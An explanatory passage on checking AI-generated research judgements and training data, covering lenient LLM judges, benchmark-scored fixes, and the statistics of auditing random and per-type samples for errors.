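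Language models that judge research ideas can also be too lenient. In *SoundnessBench* (2026), Llama 3.3 70B recognised every proposal that experts considered sound but only 5.4% of the unsound ones. With a more aggressive prompt, it recognised 55.6% of the unsound proposals but only 74.4% of the sound ones.

Experiments can replace some of these opinions with measurements. Researchers at Anthropic had AI agents devise and test fixes for known faults in models' behaviour, and judged each fix by its score on a benchmark. This helps only when the benchmark measures what matters, and such benchmarks are hard to design for research on the risks of future systems.

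### Auditing a sample

A person can check examples in subjects that no program can, but not millions of them. Fortunately, a random sample can limit how common errors are likely to be. If a share p of a large collection is wrong, the chance that a random sample of n examples contains no errors is:

chance of no errors = (1 − p)ⁿ

Suppose an expert checks 300 random examples and finds no errors. If 1% of the collection were wrong, the chance of finding none would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9%, so the developer can be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 1%. The same sample size works for a hundred thousand examples or a hundred million. At six minutes per example, the check would take 30 hours. Lowering the limit to 0.1% would require checking about 3,000 examples without finding an error, which would take 300 hours.

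A set of examples can have a low overall error rate and still be consistently wrong on one kind of problem. Suppose 1% of the examples involve converting units and all of these are wrong, while the other 99% are right. A random sample of 100 has about a 37% chance (0.99¹⁰⁰) of including none of the wrong ones. The developer might then train a model that gets most unit conversions wrong.

Checking examples of every question type makes an expert less likely to miss errors confined to one type. Suppose a collection has 100 types of equal size, one of which is unit conversion, and half of the unit conversions are wrong. Checking one example of each type has a 50% chance of finding one of these errors, compared with 39% for checking 100 random examples. Checking three of each type raises the chance to 87.5%, compared with 78% for 300 random examples. Auto-CoT takes one question from each cluster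 of related questions for a similar reason.

Sampling by type has little advantage, however, if the model's errors are spread evenly across the types. This would happen if the model went wrong whenever a question contained a negation, and negations were equally common in every type. When the types differ in size, the developer also has to weight each type's error rate by its share of the collection to estimate the overall error rate.

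The expert should review a sample of the examples that every automatic check approved, as well as those on which the checks disagree, because errors that the solver and verifier share appear only among the approved examples. Each new round of self-training needs a new sample, because the updated model may make different mistakes.

These calculations assume that the expert notices every error. In the experiment by Park and colleagues, people noticed a missing step in an explanation only 39% of the time. If an expert did no better and every error was a missing step, finding no errors in 300 examples would show only that the error rate was below about 2.5%.
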